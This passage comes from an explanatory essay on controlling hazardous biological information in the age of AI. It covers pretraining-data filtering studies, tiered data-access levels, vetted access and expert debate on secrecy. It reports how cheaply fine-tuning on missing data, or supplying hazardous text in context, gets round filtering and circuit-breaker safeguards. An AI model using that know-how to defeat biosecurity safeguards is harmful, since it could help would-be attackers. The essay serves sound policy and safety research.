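Atanda and colleagues point out that the grid can give the same likelihood score to a 1% chance of misuse and a 0.01% chance. If misuse would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 10,000 in the first case and 100 in the second. They therefore advise special care, and possibly a direct calculation, for unlikely but very severe events, which include most of the biological attacks that people worry about.

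Reviewers can remove a method or restrict who receives the results. They could also change the arrangement of the information by asking an author to publish conclusions without an ordered guide to the evidence. RAND tested the questions on invented scenarios and some of its own projects. Those trials could show whether researchers were able to use the forms, but not whether the resulting decisions reduced risk. Information shared with a small audience can also spread further. One expert told the RAND team that it is very hard to control where information goes after the government receives it.

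### Removing text from a model's training data

No review board could check every answer a chatbot compiles. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the hazardous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They were mainly interested in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove safeguards its developer added after training.

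Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each training document for terms on a specialist list. If a document contained at least two of them, a small language model judged whether it was about the unwanted topics or was ordinary biology. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had flagged, which removed about 8% of the main training set. They trained several models from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns.

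The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a test that did not show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added test, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

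The filter was also harder to undo than earlier safeguards, which further training on relevant text can often defeat within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). However, a later estimate put the computing cost of such an attack at less than $100, assuming that the attacker already had suitable text.

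O'Brien and colleagues think that assembling good text for training a filtered model could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If so, an attacker would spend hundreds of times as much on the compilation as on training the model with it. The filter's protection therefore depends on the cost of finding the text, and a ready-made compilation would remove most of that protection. As a precaution, the researchers kept their collection of filtered-out documents private, although the documents came from existing datasets.

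### A model that reads what it never learned

A filtered model can still use hazardous text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when they could see the relevant summary. Filtering had removed facts from the models but left them able to read and explain, so a user or search tool that supplies the facts can get around the filtering.

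The experiment does not show how well such a model would compile published information. Each summary contained the answer to its question, so the models did not have to find sources, choose between conflicting ones or combine several. A model with 6.9 billion parameters might do those things badly even with access to the whole literature, while a much larger filtered model might do them well.

A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing when the model deals with an unwanted topic. It made the models worse at using the summaries and worked well with filtering. But no combination the researchers tried withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the text. Teaching models false information about the unwanted topics did not help much and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

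In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the search loophole may not matter much, because anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly. This is a form of the already-public defense. The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it, because models helped novices who could already search the web, but those models had not gone through this kind of filter. To settle the question, researchers would have to give one group of novices a filtered model with web search and another group an unfiltered one, and compare their scores on harmless tasks.

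### The 2026 test on protein models

Filtering may be even less effective for the specialized models that biologists use to study proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and left different sets of viral proteins out of the training data.

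The filter mainly affected performance on viral proteins. In one test, models predicted how changes to a protein affect it. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones (95% interval, 13% to 60%). The filter therefore reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models than in smaller ones.

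However, further training on the missing data restored the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, because most of it is already in public databases. Biologists built these protein collections long ago, whereas an attacker who wants to retrain a chatbot may have to build a collection of text first.

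Both results are limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they measured skill at predicting features of viral proteins, which is very different from the ability to cause harm. They acknowledged that their main conclusion might be an information hazard. They published it to show that other safeguards are necessary, but withheld the trained models, the filtered data and the code for retraining.

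One finding in favor of controls on data is that a model that had not seen a particular family of viruses learned little about it from other families. If this holds generally, keeping new data on a family out of circulation could limit what anyone's model can do with that family, while filtering one company's training set could affect only that company's models.

### Five levels of access to new data

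Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controls of this kind in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They divide biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much the data might help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority would stay at level 0, with no restrictions. The controls accumulate as the levels rise:

| Level | Condition for access | Examples of added security |
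|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access | Records of use, limits on how fast people can download |
| 2 | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| 3 | Approval of the intended use | A secure research environment |
| 4 | Screening in advance | A secure environment with stricter checks, such as facial recognition |

In a secure research environment, scientists run their programs on the data but cannot take it away, and staff check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also have to stop scientists from exporting models trained there, since a model might retain much of what someone could learn from the data.

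The download limits resemble the old database that counted how many sensitive entries each user had seen, and both depend on every request going through a single gateway. The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not affect a review of existing papers, but it could keep a future collection from becoming public.

An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to be specific enough that a scientist can tell which level applies. They should state, for instance, how much data of a given type brings a dataset under control. The rules would therefore partly cover compilations, and the board would have to decide how many harmless items make a sensitive list, a question the American Army could not answer.

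The proposal depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' view that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for AI to gain dangerous abilities, and that genetic sequences alone will often not be enough. They acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this became common. Some of the proposed security tools also do not work well yet. For example, hidden marks are hard to preserve when somebody edits the data.

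Delays in granting access could be harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) already screens requests for human genetic data, and its committees can take months. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. They would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. A companion article in Science, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), adds that governments should regularly reassess the restrictions.

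A blog post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), applies the outbreak exception to the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research between those dates might have fallen under the higher levels. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had even met.

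The post praises the proposal and presents this as a design problem. The restrictions could lift automatically when a new disease appears in people, and the panel could restore them later. But the panel could not take back what scientists had shared in the meantime, and data on a dangerous new virus appear fastest in the first months of an outbreak.

### Choosing users instead of facts

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, applies the idea of levels to software. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI recommends tighter access for riskier tools, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify that they are. Controlling access also lets a tool's owner see how people use it, which is impossible once they have downloaded it.

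General chatbots could work in a similar way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. They found that a filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given, and this weakness of filtering would be useful here. The model could use the database to help a virologist, but could not provide that knowledge to other users because it had never learned it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that confines hazardous knowledge to one part of a model during training. The developer can then release a version without that part and keep the complete version for approved users.

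Of these measures, vetting comes closest to testing counterfactual availability, because it treats the reader as part of the risk. It also leaves the facts and their arrangement intact for people who need them, so a doctor can get the clear summary even if the company refuses it to an anonymous beginner.

The main weakness of vetting users is that a check on qualifications admits the people who could do the most with the information. The scientists whose use of Claude worried Anthropic in September 2026 had training, and some had laboratories, so many of them might have passed such a check. Better vetting would also examine the purpose of the work and monitor what users do afterwards, but this costs more and intrudes on honest researchers. Vetting by one company also achieves little if anyone can get equally good answers from an open-weight model.

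The medical environments show that vetted access can work on a large scale, but they were built to protect patients' privacy. Staff can stop a file of patient records from leaving the system, but a scientist can still leave remembering an idea. In biology, one remembered sentence might supply the hardest part of what someone was missing.

### What secrecy costs the people working on defense

Biosecurity specialists disagree sharply about how much information to hide. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked experienced people in the field and published 11 replies without names in *Anonymous answers*. It chose people it trusted, so the replies show a range of opinion but not how common each view is.

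The most cautious respondent worried about attention hazards and would disclose threats publicly only when there was no other way to reach the right audience. Another complained about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second paper explaining how to misuse it. The second paper may contain no new experiment, so this is a complaint about compilation. An influential American report had recommended in 2004 that all pathogen sequences be published, but a third respondent thought this no longer made sense. This person doubted that anyone could withdraw what was already public but saw no reason to publicize the sequences of new threats. Controls that cover only new data rest on roughly the same reasoning.

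Others thought the field was already too secretive. One respondent had struggled as a newcomer to learn what problem biosecurity was trying to solve, because nobody would describe it. They said that secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and keeps out biologists, engineers and social scientists who might have solutions. Another said that a few people had gained great influence by knowing things they would not share, and that their reasoning on other subjects, where the respondent could check it, contained too many mistakes to justify that much trust.

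Pozen raised the same problem about the government's mosaic claims, and the type H case shows that experts can misjudge a danger even when everyone acts in good faith. But open debate does not require publishing everything. A skeptical expert could examine the evidence in private, as NSABB members did with the bird flu papers, and publish a judgment without the details.

One of the respondents who favored openness made almost all of the already-public defense, and had publicized the risks of the horsepox work because governments would not act on a danger they had not heard about. Another thought that exciting stories about garage-built plagues encourage attackers, while honest accounts would discourage them by showing how slow, expensive and frustrating weapons work is. That is plausible, but neither respondent offered evidence about how potential attackers react to what they read.

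The second of these respondents also gave the most concrete example of harm from secrecy. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. According to this expert, the government gives them only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, for fear of creating an information hazard, so a company may fill an order that officials would want refused. A complete list would be a hazardous compilation if published, but the government could share it privately with the companies' screening staff after vetting them, since they are few, identifiable and already responsible for stopping such orders.
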